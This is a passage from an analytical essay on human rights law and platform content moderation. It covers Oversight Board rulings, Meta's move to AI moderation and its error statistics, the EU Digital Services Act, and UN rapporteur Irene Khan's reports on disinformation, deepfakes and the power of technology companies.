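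The Board found no fault with the clarity of the rules and accepted preventing violence as a legitimate aim. On necessity, it held that this removal served no legitimate aim, since applying the policy to a satirical drawing did nothing to further the policy's proper purpose. The Board then judged the bank as a system, calling its design "extremely disproportionate" because one wrong entry had caused so many removals and weak controls had let the error continue.

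This partly answers Douek's complaint that a test built for individual cases does not fit decisions made in bulk, because the Board applied proportionality to the number of people affected by an engineering choice. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but forbade it to publish the figure, so outsiders cannot check the Board's conclusion or tell whether the 215 people who appealed were most of those affected or a tiny minority. The Board cited General Comment 34 in this decision but none of the rapporteurs' reports.

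Meta accepted part of the Board's advice in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. Some of its teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses removals of an image after a small number of successful appeals so that someone can review the image again. A circuit breaker might have led Meta to take the cartoon out of the bank after the first few appeals. Meta would not set a single deadline for all its banks, and it refused to publish their error rates, saying the figures could confuse people without more context.

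### A war video that software left up

Automated moderation can also cause problems by leaving content up. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a user in the Philippines posted a video of ruined buildings on a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source. The video was labelled "Live now" and supposedly filmed in Haifa, but was very similar to one that Agence France-Presse had identified as AI-generated. It received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, who had more material than they could handle and never reached it.

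The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) overturned Meta's decision to leave the video unlabelled. The Board agreed that the video should have stayed up, since it was unlikely to contribute to imminent violence, but said it needed a "High Risk AI" label, which only Meta's in-house policy staff could apply. For video, even the ordinary "AI info" label depended on users disclosing that they had used AI, and this user had a strong incentive not to.

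Under legality, the Board noted that its own decisions contained the only detailed public description of Meta's three labels. Under necessity, it preferred a label to removal because it was less intrusive, and cited Kaye's 2019 remark that companies have a broader range of tools than States. It also cited his 2018 demand for clear rules and two of Irene Khan's reports on information in armed conflict.

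The Board's treatment of the aim is less convincing. It repeated its view that preventing people from being misled is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression, and then relied on the aim of preventing physical harm, even though it had just found that this video was unlikely to cause any. The Board could have argued that a label scarcely restricts expression, because it adds information and leaves the post alone. It could also have argued that the label protects the rights of others, because civilians under fire have a right to receive reliable information. Some members also wanted Meta to show the video to fewer people. They would need the second argument, since demotion is much harder to describe as merely adding information.

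The Board gave generated output no special status in this decision. It asked whether Meta could label or remove what a person had posted, not whether the video was protected before anyone posted it. It would treat a doctored photograph the same way.

Two decisions in September 2026 produced stricter results. In one case, a fake video showed a Scottish Labour councillor accusing refugees in general of sexual violence. The councillor and another person reported it, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l’Oversight Board ribalta la scelta*, Meta's systems again failed to prioritize the reports. The majority ordered removal under the hate speech rules. A minority thought the video attacked the politician's supposed opinions and deserved the greater tolerance due to political speech. The other video ridiculed a young Muslim woman who campaigned for education about menstrual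 health. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that Meta had automatically closed both the complaint and the appeal. Kaye's 2018 objection to automated appeals concerned people whose posts are removed, but it applies equally to people harmed by a post.

### Meta's changes since January 2025

Meta made large changes to its moderation while the Board was deciding these cases. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace outside fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users, and concentrate its automated searches on illegal content and the most severe violations. It also loosened its hate speech rules. NZ Herald's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta’s new hate-speech rules* reports, for example, that users may now describe gay people as mentally ill. The Board criticised the changes that April and asked Meta to enforce its bullying rules better.

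The three-part test would seldom allow a State to punish such a remark, so the new rules are closer to Article 19(3) in this respect. But Meta's human rights due diligence should also cover the people the change exposes to more abuse.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75 per cent after the changes. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* objects that a company which removes much less will make fewer mistakes, and notes a 20 per cent drop in the bullying and harassment that Meta's systems found before users reported it. The objection is sound for the number of mistakes, but the share of removals that are wrong falls only if the posts that Meta has stopped removing were mostly the doubtful ones.

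The second change was to give much more of the work to large language models. In 2025 Meta replaced about half of its requests for human moderation with these models, and it planned to replace more than 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors as these systems proved better than its existing methods. People would still have a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

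### Can software judge context now?

Kaye's 2018 premise was that algorithms could not assess cultural context or detect irony. The older classifiers he had in mind, including the one that removed the cancer post, fit that description. The new models are clearly better. Meta says they can adapt to fast-changing slang and code words and work in the languages of 98 per cent of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. In early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Across its content policies, the company says, the models make 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 per cent more real violations.

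These are Meta's own tests. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the accounts of the tests it consulted do not explain what counted as an error or which languages were covered. The languages matter because an average can improve while some users do worse. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 5 per cent of posts in every language, while a model makes mistakes on 4 per cent of posts in the major languages, which account for 95 per cent of the total, and on 11 per cent of posts in the others. The model makes 4.35 mistakes per hundred posts overall, 13 per cent fewer than the reviewers, but more than twice as many as they do in the smaller languages.

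Those figures are invented, but Meta employees have described a similar pattern. They told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems misread context, especially in languages other than English, and often delete harmless posts. Cuts had left some moderation teams at a half or a third of their former size, so users found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision. The employees spoke anonymously and gave no error rates.

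Counts by outside groups do not supply the missing information. The monitoring organisation Repro Uncensored recorded 657 incidents of suspected digital censorship in the first half of 2026. Infobae says 514 of them were on Meta's platforms, whereas *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) attributes all 657 to Meta. Even the lower figure is well above the 210 the group recorded on Meta in the whole of 2025. The group counts only the cases it can document, and these cases do not establish that the removals were wrong or that AI caused them.

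The evidence on particular groups comes mostly from individual cases. In 2026 the Board overturned the removal of a Brazilian post celebrating older lesbian couples. The post used "sapatão", a slur that many lesbians have reclaimed. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* reports that the Board found "repeated errors" in Meta's handling of such words. Human reviewers can also miss context if the company shows them only part of a post. Meta's reviewers had judged and removed one image without considering the rest of the post, and that image did not contain the word.

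Irony raises a further difficulty. Meta defended leaving up the video of the Scottish councillor partly on the ground that it was apparently satire, while most of the Board saw an accusation against all refugees. When experienced people disagree like this, it is unclear what a correct answer from software would be. Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may also learn those reviewers' habitual misunderstandings. Fasching and Lelkes found that leading models classify the same content differently, which suggests that the choice of model will settle some of these disputes without anyone noticing.

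Other failures come from how automated systems judge an account's activity rather than its posts. On a Saturday in October 2026, with "No Kings" protests against President Trump planned across the United States, Meta's automated systems disabled the movement's Instagram account. Meta first blamed a very high frequency of posts, shares or comments, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that Meta later said the main trigger was a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour. The planned protests made heavy activity on the account predictable.

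The Board said the account should have been in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives certain accounts extra review before the company acts against them. That would probably have prevented this mistake, but the programme would not help a local organiser Meta has never heard of.

Kaye's premise about what software can do with language is therefore no longer true in general. His conclusion that people must be able to reverse software's decisions has held up better, because the cartoon and the No Kings account both disappeared even though no words were misread.

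### What a filter with 99 per cent accuracy does

As with the hate speech detectors, precision falls sharply when violations are rare, even if the filter is much more accurate. Suppose 1,000 of one million posts break a rule, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If the platform deletes every flagged post, it removes 950 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, and leaves up 50 that break the rule.

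The classifier is right about 989,960 posts out of a million, so the company could truthfully claim 99 per cent accuracy. But only 950 of its 10,940 removals are correct, or about 9 per cent. One violation in a thousand is a realistic rate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an estimated prevalence of 0.07 to 0.08 per cent for adult nudity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. This was a fall, which Meta attributes to its use of language models.

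To show that these deletions are necessary, the platform has to consider milder alternatives. The second row below assumes that a person checks every flagged post and is right 95 per cent of the time. The third assumes that engineers set the software to act only at a much higher confidence score. These assumptions are also invented.

| Arrangement | Violations removed | Harmless posts removed | Correct share of removals |
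|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9 per cent |
| Software, then a human check | About 900 | About 500 | 64 per cent |
| Software with a stricter setting | 700 | 100 | 88 per cent |

Human checking saves about 9,500 harmless posts and misses about 50 more violations. At a minute per post, it would take 182 hours of work, which a large company can easily provide. It is therefore very hard to call deletion by software alone necessary for ordinary nudity. The answer may differ for an intimate picture posted for revenge, because a delay of several hours could do lasting harm. In the cancer case, the Board accepted that software may need to remove such pictures and child abuse images at once, provided that the company audits the results and lets users appeal to a person.

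The stricter setting leaves up 250 more violations than the original but spares 9,890 harmless posts. The original setting therefore removes about 40 harmless posts for each additional violation it catches. Whether that is proportionate depends on the kind of violation. Few people would accept that ratio to remove pictures of nipples, but many might if the 250 posts were credible threats to kill someone. A platform that uses the same setting for both has not really applied the test.

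Appeals would correct little of the damage. If 2 per cent of the people who lost harmless posts appealed, and every appeal succeeded, the platform would restore about 200 of the 9,990 posts. The random audit that the Board recommended would be a better way to detect a bad setting.

### The figures platforms now publish

Since late 2025, Meta has published its overall "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. At the end of June 2026 this averaged around 91 per cent on Facebook, up from more than 90 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, and around 92 per cent on Instagram, up from more than 87 per cent. To match this precision while still catching 95 per cent of violations, the classifier in the example would have to flag only about one harmless post in 10,600, instead of one in a hundred.

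By Meta's own measure, roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook is still a mistake. Meta also gives a figure that sounds much more reassuring, saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the content on its platforms in the third quarter of 2025. But users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1 per cent of every 100 billion is 100 million. A platform-wide average also cannot show whether Meta's nudity filter or its matching banks perform far worse than the rest, which the Board wanted to know in 2022.

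The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or reduce its visibility. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal procedures in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents the nearly 50 million reversals as a success for users' rights. They are a success, but the platforms withdrew these decisions only after someone objected.

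The 30 per cent figure covers only contested decisions, including those made by human moderators, so it is not an error rate for software or for moderation in general. It is compatible with Meta's claim that its decisions are right about nine times out of ten.

The Act also requires platforms to publish how much content they remove and the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, as the European Commission explains. Together with the appeal figures, this covers most of the removal statistics Kaye requested in August 2018 and adds the error rate, which he had not requested. The Act does not require platforms to publish how often moderators approve their software's suggestions, which Kaye had also requested.

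Platforms published their first reports in a common format in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The largest must report twice a year. The new format breaks down the performance of automated systems by language, which could reveal disparities hidden by Meta's global average. But the breakdown covers the EU, so a Brazilian user whose post is removed because a filter works poorly in Portuguese can learn only what the figures for Portugal show.

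Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the company, as the Act allows. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, hears complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It resembles the industry-wide council Kaye proposed in 2018. It also accepts complaints about posts that a platform has left up, so someone in the councillor's position could use it if she lived in the EU.

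## Khan's reports on disinformation, deepfakes and the power of AI companies

Like the Oversight Board, Irene Khan held that preventing people from being misled is not in itself a reason to restrict expression. She took this position in April 2021, eight months after she succeeded Kaye. She kept his framework, which applied the three-part test to States and the UN Guiding Principles to companies, but she thought better moderation would achieve little unless platforms also changed how they make money. Over the next five years, her focus moved from the posts companies remove to the posts they promote, and then to the companies' own power.

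### Why falsehood is not enough

In *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, Khan (2021) defined disinformation as false information spread intentionally to cause serious social harm, and misinformation as false information spread unknowingly. She recognised that the distinction makes little difference to victims. A neighbour who forwards a malicious rumour in good faith still spreads it and makes it more believable.

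Article 19(2) protects both true and false statements. A State that wants to restrict a false statement must show a close and concrete connection between the statement and an interest listed in Article 19(3). Khan says the key considerations are how directly the statement leads to harm, and how severe and immediate that harm is. The following table applies her approach to false statements invented as examples.

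| False statement | Listed interest | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "Polls close at five" (they close at eight), posted on election day | Other people's right to vote | A narrow, temporary ban could pass |
| "Drinking bleach cures the fever", posted during an epidemic | Public health | A restriction could pass if people are likely to act on the claim |
| "The minister took a bribe" | The minister's reputation | A civil claim may be available, but not a prosecution |
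| "The moon landings were staged" | None | No restriction |

Many governments had skipped this analysis. At least 17 States passed laws against problematic information about the pandemic in a single year. Singapore's statute defines a statement as false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", which Khan criticised as circular. She also objected that the law gave ministers unfettered discretion with no judge to check them. According to figures she cited, at least 34 journalists were jailed on "fake news" charges in 2020, up from one in 2012.

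She is stricter with governments than with private citizens, who may be carelessly wrong without losing the protection of Article 19. Governments should not make statements that they know, or should reasonably know, to be false. One of her examples is the Myanmar army's "true news information team", which posted doctored and mislabelled photographs during the Rohingya crisis. A government that spreads a false story while suppressing other sources denies the public its right to seek and receive information.

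In the 2021 report, Khan discusses AI mostly as a tool for removing speech and a channel that distorts it. Like Kaye, she wants people involved in removal decisions, especially when someone could get hurt. She adds that users did not appear able to appeal when a platform labelled or demoted a post. She mentions AI-generated content only in passing, when she refers to deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, recordings or videos.

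Under Khan's approach, a deepfake that someone posts has the same protection as any other false or satirical statement, because a person is imparting it. She does not apply Article 19 to generated output itself. Her definition of disinformation does not cover a scandal that a chatbot invents about a politician, because the software does not intend harm. A user who believes the story and repeats it is spreading misinformation.

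### Manipulation without consent

In 2018 Kaye had no test for when a ranked feed interferes with the absolute right to hold opinions. Khan proposes one based on "the knowledge and consent of the rights holder". She accepts that other people influence our opinions all the time and that exposure to many influences is part of being autonomous. Under her test, influence violates the right only when someone manipulates a person's thinking without that person's knowledge or consent. She names platform recommendations and microtargeting, which means choosing messages for small groups according to data about them, among the techniques that can do this. She concludes in paragraph 36 that such techniques "contravene the right to freedom of opinion".

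That conclusion is too broad. It would cover a newspaper editor who picks a frightening photograph and a supermarket that puts sweets by the till, since neither asks the public for consent, yet nobody thinks they breach a right that allows no exceptions. In a footnote, Khan quotes a narrower rule from Aswad, who would find a violation only when someone deliberately tries to influence a person by non-consensual means and the effort overwhelms the person's mental autonomy or manipulates their reasoning. In paragraph 66, Khan says only that data collection and targeted advertising "may" violate the right.

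Aswad's version separates two cases that paragraph 36 treats alike. Suppose a political party learns from a voter's data that she is anxious about crime, and pays for her to see twenty alarming stories in the week before an election, none of them marked as advertising. She has a plausible complaint, because the party is deliberately trying to change her opinion and hiding its role. Another voter sees twenty similar stories because he clicked on the first one and the software predicted that he would click again. Nobody was trying to change his mind, though seeing the stories may still be bad for him.

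Khan does not say what counts as consent. If ticking a box is enough, a platform can satisfy her test without changing its feed. Her recommendations are more demanding, since she wants platforms to explain how their systems rank posts, let users choose the variables and show targeted advertising only to those who opt in. She also wants feeds to offer diverse viewpoints by default. This default would also influence opinion, and most users would not have asked for it. It is defensible only because the platform would disclose it and users could change it.

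### Sexual images and women who stop speaking

Khan's August 2023 report to the General Assembly (A/78/288) concerns gendered disinformation, which she describes as a strategy to silence women and people who do not conform to gender norms. Such disinformation combines falsehood, malicious intent and coordination, and draws on the audience's existing prejudices. A typical campaign portrays a female politician or journalist as sexually immoral, stupid or a danger to the family. One post may seem trivial, but hundreds can turn her colleagues and relatives against her, and she may then stop posting or leave public life.

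The report contains some evidence of this effect. One study tracked politically active women on Twitter and found strong evidence that abuse made them less willing to keep using social media. In a survey of 1,200 women journalists, 73 per cent had experienced online violence in the course of their work. Online violence includes much more than organised falsehood, and Khan acknowledges that researchers often do not separate the two.

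In her 2023 report, Khan mentions sexualised images as part of these campaigns but does not discuss images made by AI, although she does refer to a proposed EU directive that would criminalise sharing "intimate or manipulated material" without consent. She describes AI as a means of spreading content and restricting speech. Recommendation systems spread hostile stories because people react to them. Automated moderation misses abuse in coded words and pictures, but removes too much lawful speech when governments set short deadlines and heavy fines. Her 2025 report on elections does name deepfakes as one way of attacking women in public life.

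Her reasoning can nevertheless be extended to a fake sexual video of a candidate. A law against publishing it would protect the candidate's privacy and reputation, which are among the rights of others under Article 19(3), and would also protect her ability to campaign. A label would be a poor alternative. It can correct viewers' beliefs about a building in Haifa, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate the candidate even if nobody believes it. Khan similarly considers labels and fact-checks much less effective against gendered disinformation, because it relies on existing prejudice. A law that prohibited only deceptive images would also fall short, because it would not cover a video openly marked as AI-generated.

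The law would still need careful limits. A minister would have to tolerate a crude AI cartoon of her asleep in parliament, because it is satire. Khan also warns that women can become the targets of laws that supposedly protect them or public morals. In Indonesia, survivors of sexual violence who described their experiences online have faced prosecution for criminal defamation.

Khan insists that women should never have to choose between speech and safety. This is right when both rights belong to the same woman, because threats that drive her offline leave her with neither. It does not settle conflicts between her rights and another person's expression. Seven paragraphs later, Khan says that fighting gendered disinformation while upholding human rights "requires a careful balancing of interests".

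### Generative AI in the 2024 elections

In 2024, more than half of the world's voting-age population lived in countries that held national, regional or local elections. Many people expected AI-generated content to disrupt these elections. In *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age*, Khan (2025) reported that interference from generative AI "did not materialize to the extent anticipated". She still considered it an emerging concern and wanted any assessment of the risks to consider local conditions.

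Campaigns can use AI to tailor messages or fabricate evidence, and fact-checkers can use it to work faster. Khan seems more worried about AI that chooses what people see, which she says is affecting how people form opinions "in disturbing ways that are not fully understood". She repeats her 2021 view that manipulating people's thinking without their consent breaches the absolute right to hold opinions, but does not refine that test.

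Her most striking example comes from the campaign group Global Witness, which examined recommendations before Germany's 2025 election. It found that 78 per cent of the political content recommended on TikTok, and 64 per cent on X, supported the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, which was polling below 25 per cent. The algorithms may have favoured the party, or its supporters may have posted more and attracted more clicks. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much content each party's supporters produced and how users responded to it.

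Khan observes that automated systems make most moderation decisions and that this is one reason platforms remove too much political speech. Platforms also fail to remove some of what they should. She cites complaints that they overlook abuse against Black and Asian-American women while removing too much of what those women write.

Khan sets out mostly familiar duties for companies. They should carry out human rights due diligence, with extra care around elections, and apply the same basic standards everywhere. Her main evidence that companies were retreating from these duties is that the largest platforms had cut staff since 2022, especially in safety teams, while spending more on AI. Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States was part of the same trend. In her view, platforms are complicit in censorship if they agree to government demands for removals that human rights law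 would not permit. At a minimum, they should publish the demands and their responses.

In this report AI has all three roles, since Khan also discusses it as a source of content. She mostly treats generated content as a danger, but one of her examples of good practice is a chatbot that Argentina's National Electoral Chamber launched with Meta's support to give voters up-to-date information about elections. Khan lists it among the measures by which States fulfil the right to information. She does not say whether the program composes its answers or selects from prepared ones, and she does not discuss who is speaking when it replies. Even so, she accepts that a machine's answer can serve a person's right to receive information. A user claiming a right to a commercial chatbot's answer would need a further argument, because the Argentine chatbot gives out official information that the State already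 has a duty to provide.

### States and companies as partners

In October 2025, Khan addressed the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, for the last time. According to the Order of Malta's *Theresa Bulfon, Diplomatic Trainee, Addressed the Third Committee on Freedom of Expression* (2025), she warned that powerful political and corporate interests were resetting the rules of freedom online. Billions of people depend on platforms owned by a few companies, whose moderation and algorithm choices directly affect human rights. AI appears here as a tool and a channel, but the joint declaration on AI that she signed with regional experts the same month covers it much more fully.

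She developed the argument in her final report to the Human Rights Council, A/HRC/62/67, which CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* dates to 11 June 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’* gives the fullest account. Khan argues that State authority and the power of dominant technology companies are converging, leaving less room for expression. She calls the owners of the largest platforms and AI companies "tech oligarchs" and says they have more influence over global information than traditional media owners ever had. In her view, those harmed are journalists who lose their livelihoods, women silenced by abuse, and children.

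Convergence between governments and companies can take several forms. A government may order a platform to remove its critics' posts, and the platform may agree in order to stay in the market. A government may also protect its own companies from regulation abroad, or leave a platform alone because the platform's choices benefit the government politically. Khan is concerned about all of these, but the remedies differ. Stronger regulators may help if a company is irresponsible, but they make matters worse if the government wants to censor.

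At a press conference recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, Khan illustrated the imbalance of power by saying that a single digital company has revenue greater than the GDP of 130 countries, and that a platform with 3 billion monthly users has more users than any country has people. She did not name the companies, though Meta's largest platforms are about that size. The revenue comparison overstates the company's relative size, because revenue counts all sales while GDP counts only value added.

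Size does not reliably protect a company from a determined government. Khan's own 2021 report gives an example from Vietnam, where the authorities reportedly took Facebook's local servers offline for seven weeks in 2020. The company then agreed to censor much more "anti-State" content, and it closed the accounts of many human rights defenders. Vietnam could apply this pressure because it was willing to cut off its own people's access. A democracy that wants only an audit or a risk assessment could not justify making the same threat. The imbalance Khan describes is therefore most serious for governments that are trying to regulate lawfully.

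At the Council's debate on 17 June, some governments used Khan's argument about State and corporate power to criticise their rivals. GICJ, a Geneva human rights organisation, reports that Türkiye called the convergence of dominant States and large technology companies one of the gravest threats to free expression. Russia criticised the same convergence "in certain countries". A year earlier, Khan had cited observers who found that Türkiye's prosecutions, website blocking and takedown requests had a severe chilling effect on its 2023 elections. She also cited exiled Russian researchers who reported that at least 100,000 public organisations were promoting State propaganda on social media.

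### AI companies that write and distribute

In her final report, Khan discussed companies that both generate content and control the means of reaching people. Media Rights Agenda says she sees this combination as a serious challenge to transparency, accountability and the integrity of information.

When a search engine answers a question with its own summary instead of listing links for readers to compare, the company chooses the sources, writes the answer and decides how prominently to show it. Many readers read only the summary. According to Media Rights Agenda, Khan warns that such summaries are diverting readers from news organisations and reducing their advertising income. If enough of those organisations close, the summaries will have less original reporting to draw on, and readers will have fewer sources to check them against.

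She also warns of chatbots that form manipulative relationships with children and tools that produce sexualised images of minors, but she opposes blanket bans on social media for under-16s. At the press conference she argued that a ban would cut children off from their main source of information, then let them into a digital world at sixteen that was no safer than before. She would instead require companies to design safe products. This addresses the cause of the harm, but governments would need a regulator able to inspect those products, and children would be using them in the meantime.

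The final report covers AI as a tool, a channel and a source. Accounts of the report describe generated output as something that can mislead, harm or displace journalism, and as a reason for companies to carry out due diligence. Neither Media Rights Agenda nor CADE mentions an argument that Article 19 protects the output itself. Khan's insistence that international human rights law has no gaps, and that only political will is missing, is hard to accept. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as "information" under Article 19(2) is a legal question that political will cannot settle. She also told reporters that the companies' power challenges a system in which States have the primary duty to protect rights, and that seems to be a gap.

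### The dispute with Washington

Khan directed some of her sharpest criticism at the United States. AFP's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* (2026) reports that she objected to the US using tariffs and sanctions to dissuade other countries from regulating American platforms and AI companies. When the most powerful government does this, she said, freedom of expression becomes "fodder for geopolitics, a commodity for trade".

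The US government says it is defending free speech. President Trump's executive order of January 2025, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*, accused the previous administration of pressing platforms to suppress Americans' views. A White House memorandum the next month listed tariffs among the possible responses to foreign fines and regulations, and ordered officials to examine whether European and British rules led American companies to undermine free speech. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated with the Digital Services Act.

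There is a respectable argument here under Article 19, whatever one thinks of the tariffs. Large platforms prefer one set of rules, and Kaye found that they generally apply removals under those rules worldwide. If a company tightens its rules to avoid a European fine, it may remove an American's lawful post in the United States under pressure from a government that Americans did not elect. The Covenant, which the United States ratified in 1992, protects expression "regardless of frontiers".

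Khan argues that good regulation does not control content. In 2023 she praised the Digital Services Act because it requires companies to assess risks, undergo audits and be open about their methods, without letting the State decide which posts stay up. She contrasted it with laws that set short deadlines for removing vaguely defined material. In her 2025 report she added that some politicians use free expression to vilify minorities and describe any attempt to oppose hate speech as censorship.

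The distinction between regulating process and regulating content is sound, but a law can blur it. The draft Act required the largest platforms to reduce risks to "civil discourse" and elections. To be safe, a company may remove lawful but divisive posts even if the regulator never names one. Khan recognised this danger in 2021, when she wrote that the effect of these duties would depend on clear, narrow drafting and independent regulators. By her standard, it is a weakness that the European Commission, the EU's political executive, investigates the largest platforms under the Act, and critics in Washington are entitled to point this out.

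They should also count the nearly 50 million moderation decisions that platforms have reversed under the Act after users challenged them. A government concerned only about censorship would welcome that part of the law. A tariff penalises a country's exporters whether the disputed rule silences people or lets them appeal, so Khan's criticism of the method is convincing. If Washington objects to a foreign rule, it could identify the speech the rule suppresses and explain which part of the three-part test the rule fails.

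Khan also agrees with more of the American criticism than the dispute suggests. She said at OHCHR's press conference that governments often regulate in order to censor, and that liberal democracies were increasingly using criminal law against dissent. After an official visit to Germany in January 2026, she criticised its treatment of Palestinian and climate activists. She said the British police were arresting retired teachers for holding up a poster in support of Palestine Action, a banned protest group, which she does not consider terrorism. In her 2025 report, she recorded concerns that Brazil's electoral court had blocked accounts and ordered removals confidentially and on its own initiative.

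### The trouble with "information integrity"

Free-speech advocates have a different reason to be uneasy about Khan's work. She increasingly wrote about "information integrity", which roughly means an open environment where people can easily find accurate and independent information. This is dangerous as a legal aim, though few people would oppose it as an aspiration. It is not among the permitted grounds for restricting expression in Article 19(3), and almost any false, rude or unwelcome statement could be said to damage it. She also wrote of "polluted" information, which suggests that somebody should clean it up.

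Her definitions have also become looser, as the following comparison shows.

| Report | What disinformation requires |
|---|---|
| 2021 | False information, spread intentionally to cause serious social harm |
| 2023 | False or misleading information, with intent to cause harm |
| 2025 | False or manipulated information that causes harm or is intended to |

The 2025 definition of disinformation no longer requires intent. It can therefore cover a scandal invented by a chatbot, but it also covers an honest mistake that hurts someone, which Khan called misinformation in 2021 and deliberately kept separate. The new definition also replaces "serious social harm" with "harm". It appears in a footnote that refers to the 2021 report without explaining the difference.

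Khan argues that calling speech disinformation does not authorise restricting it. She repeats in 2025 that falsehood without harm does not justify a restriction, and that any restriction must pass the whole three-part test. She calls it "short-sighted and counterproductive" to undermine free expression in the name of fighting disinformation. Most of her remedies involve more speech. She wants governments to publish accurate information, protect journalists and support independent media, and election commissions to correct false claims about voting.

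This is a good answer to anyone who reads the reports, but it offers less protection against officials who borrow their vocabulary and leave out the test. In 2021, Khan described how this happens. Germany's network enforcement law did not prohibit disinformation, but other governments cited it to justify laws for removing "fake news" without a court order. In the June 2026 debate, India stressed the need for regulatory tools against disinformation and other online harms. China said that free expression should not be a pretext for undermining national security, social stability or public order. A UN expert's warnings about polluted information are useful to both governments.

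Khan would have reduced the risk by keeping the 2021 definition and describing the problem more evenly. In 2021 she noted that disinformation was a small subset of circulating information and that research suggested few people saw it, though its effects were real. In 2025 she wrote of a "tsunami" of disinformation, misinformation and hate speech, although the same report found less AI interference than expected.

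### Independent regulators and smaller platforms

Khan's 2026 proposals are meant to limit both governments and companies. She wants regulators who are free from political influence and apply human rights law. Such a regulator could check whether a platform had studied the effects of a new feed, or whether its appeals process worked, but could not order the platform to delete a lawful post. She also calls for stronger data protection, because detailed personal data make targeted advertising profitable.

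The second part of her plan is to break what she calls the monopoly of the large companies. Media Rights Agenda lists data portability, interoperability and competition policies for the AI sector among her recommendations. Data portability would let people take their posts and contacts with them when they leave a platform. Interoperability would let users of different platforms communicate, as customers of different telephone companies do. At present, people who dislike a platform's moderation may stay because their friends are there. If they could leave and still reach those friends, the platform would have a stronger reason to treat its users fairly.

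Competition would also make some kinds of State pressure harder to apply, because a ministry can summon a handful of companies to a meeting but cannot easily summon thousands of independent services. But a small service may have no lawyer to contest an unlawful order and no staff who speak the user's language. Telegram and the gaming platforms Discord and Twitch are already alternatives to Meta and Google, and Khan criticised them in 2025 as channels for electoral disinformation or extremist groups. More platforms would give more options both to speakers and to people who organise abuse.

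At the press conference she singled out federated services as one of several "green shoots", according to the United Nations' *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*. On a federated network, many groups run their own servers and exchange posts, much as email providers exchange messages. Each group sets its own rules and can refuse to exchange posts with a server that tolerates harassment. This prevents a single owner from changing the feed for everyone, but it also leaves auditors without a single company to examine, and someone abused from twenty servers may have to complain to twenty administrators.

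Shared institutions could take on some of this burden. In her 2025 report, Khan described a South African portal where the public can report harmful content online. The country's electoral commission set it up with Media Monitoring Africa, a non-governmental organisation. Independent experts assess each complaint and advise on what to do. The portal keeps a public archive of complaints, and people can appeal. Small platforms could share such a body, much like Kaye's social media council.

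## Guidance from the UN human rights office on platforms and generative AI

OHCHR writes more cautiously than Irene Khan, who could call platform owners "tech oligarchs" because she spoke only for herself. Its staff work for the High Commissioner for Human Rights, and governments commission many of its reports through the Human Rights Council and then debate them there. A rapporteur can choose a subject that governments would rather avoid and argue for a reading of the law that no court has yet adopted. OHCHR has the advantage of being able to work with the same companies for years, as it does in the B-Tech Project, its programme for applying the UN Guiding Principles to technology companies.

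The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the rapporteurs share ideas and sometimes staff. Marcelo Daher, who helped present OHCHR's guidance on content moderation in 2021, had earlier worked for David Kaye.

### Five actions on content moderation

OHCHR presented that guidance to reporters in Geneva on 14 July 2021. Peggy Hicks, one of its directors, said that States had adopted about 40 laws on social media in two years and were considering 30 more. In her view, virtually every country that had legislated on online content had put human rights at risk. She blamed vague definitions, the outsourcing of regulators' work to companies, unrealistic removal deadlines, officials' power to order removals without a judge, and overreliance on algorithms.

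The UN's *OHCHR / INTERNET CONTENT SHUTDOWNS* (2021), a record of the briefing, gives OHCHR's five proposed actions in this order:

1. Focus on process, not content. Regulators should look at how platforms amplify or restrict posts, and people should review complex decisions instead of leaving them to algorithms.
2. Base any restriction of content on law. Restrictions should be clear, narrow, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.
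3. Be transparent. Companies should explain how they curate and moderate content and how they share information with others. States should disclose their requests for removals and for users' data.
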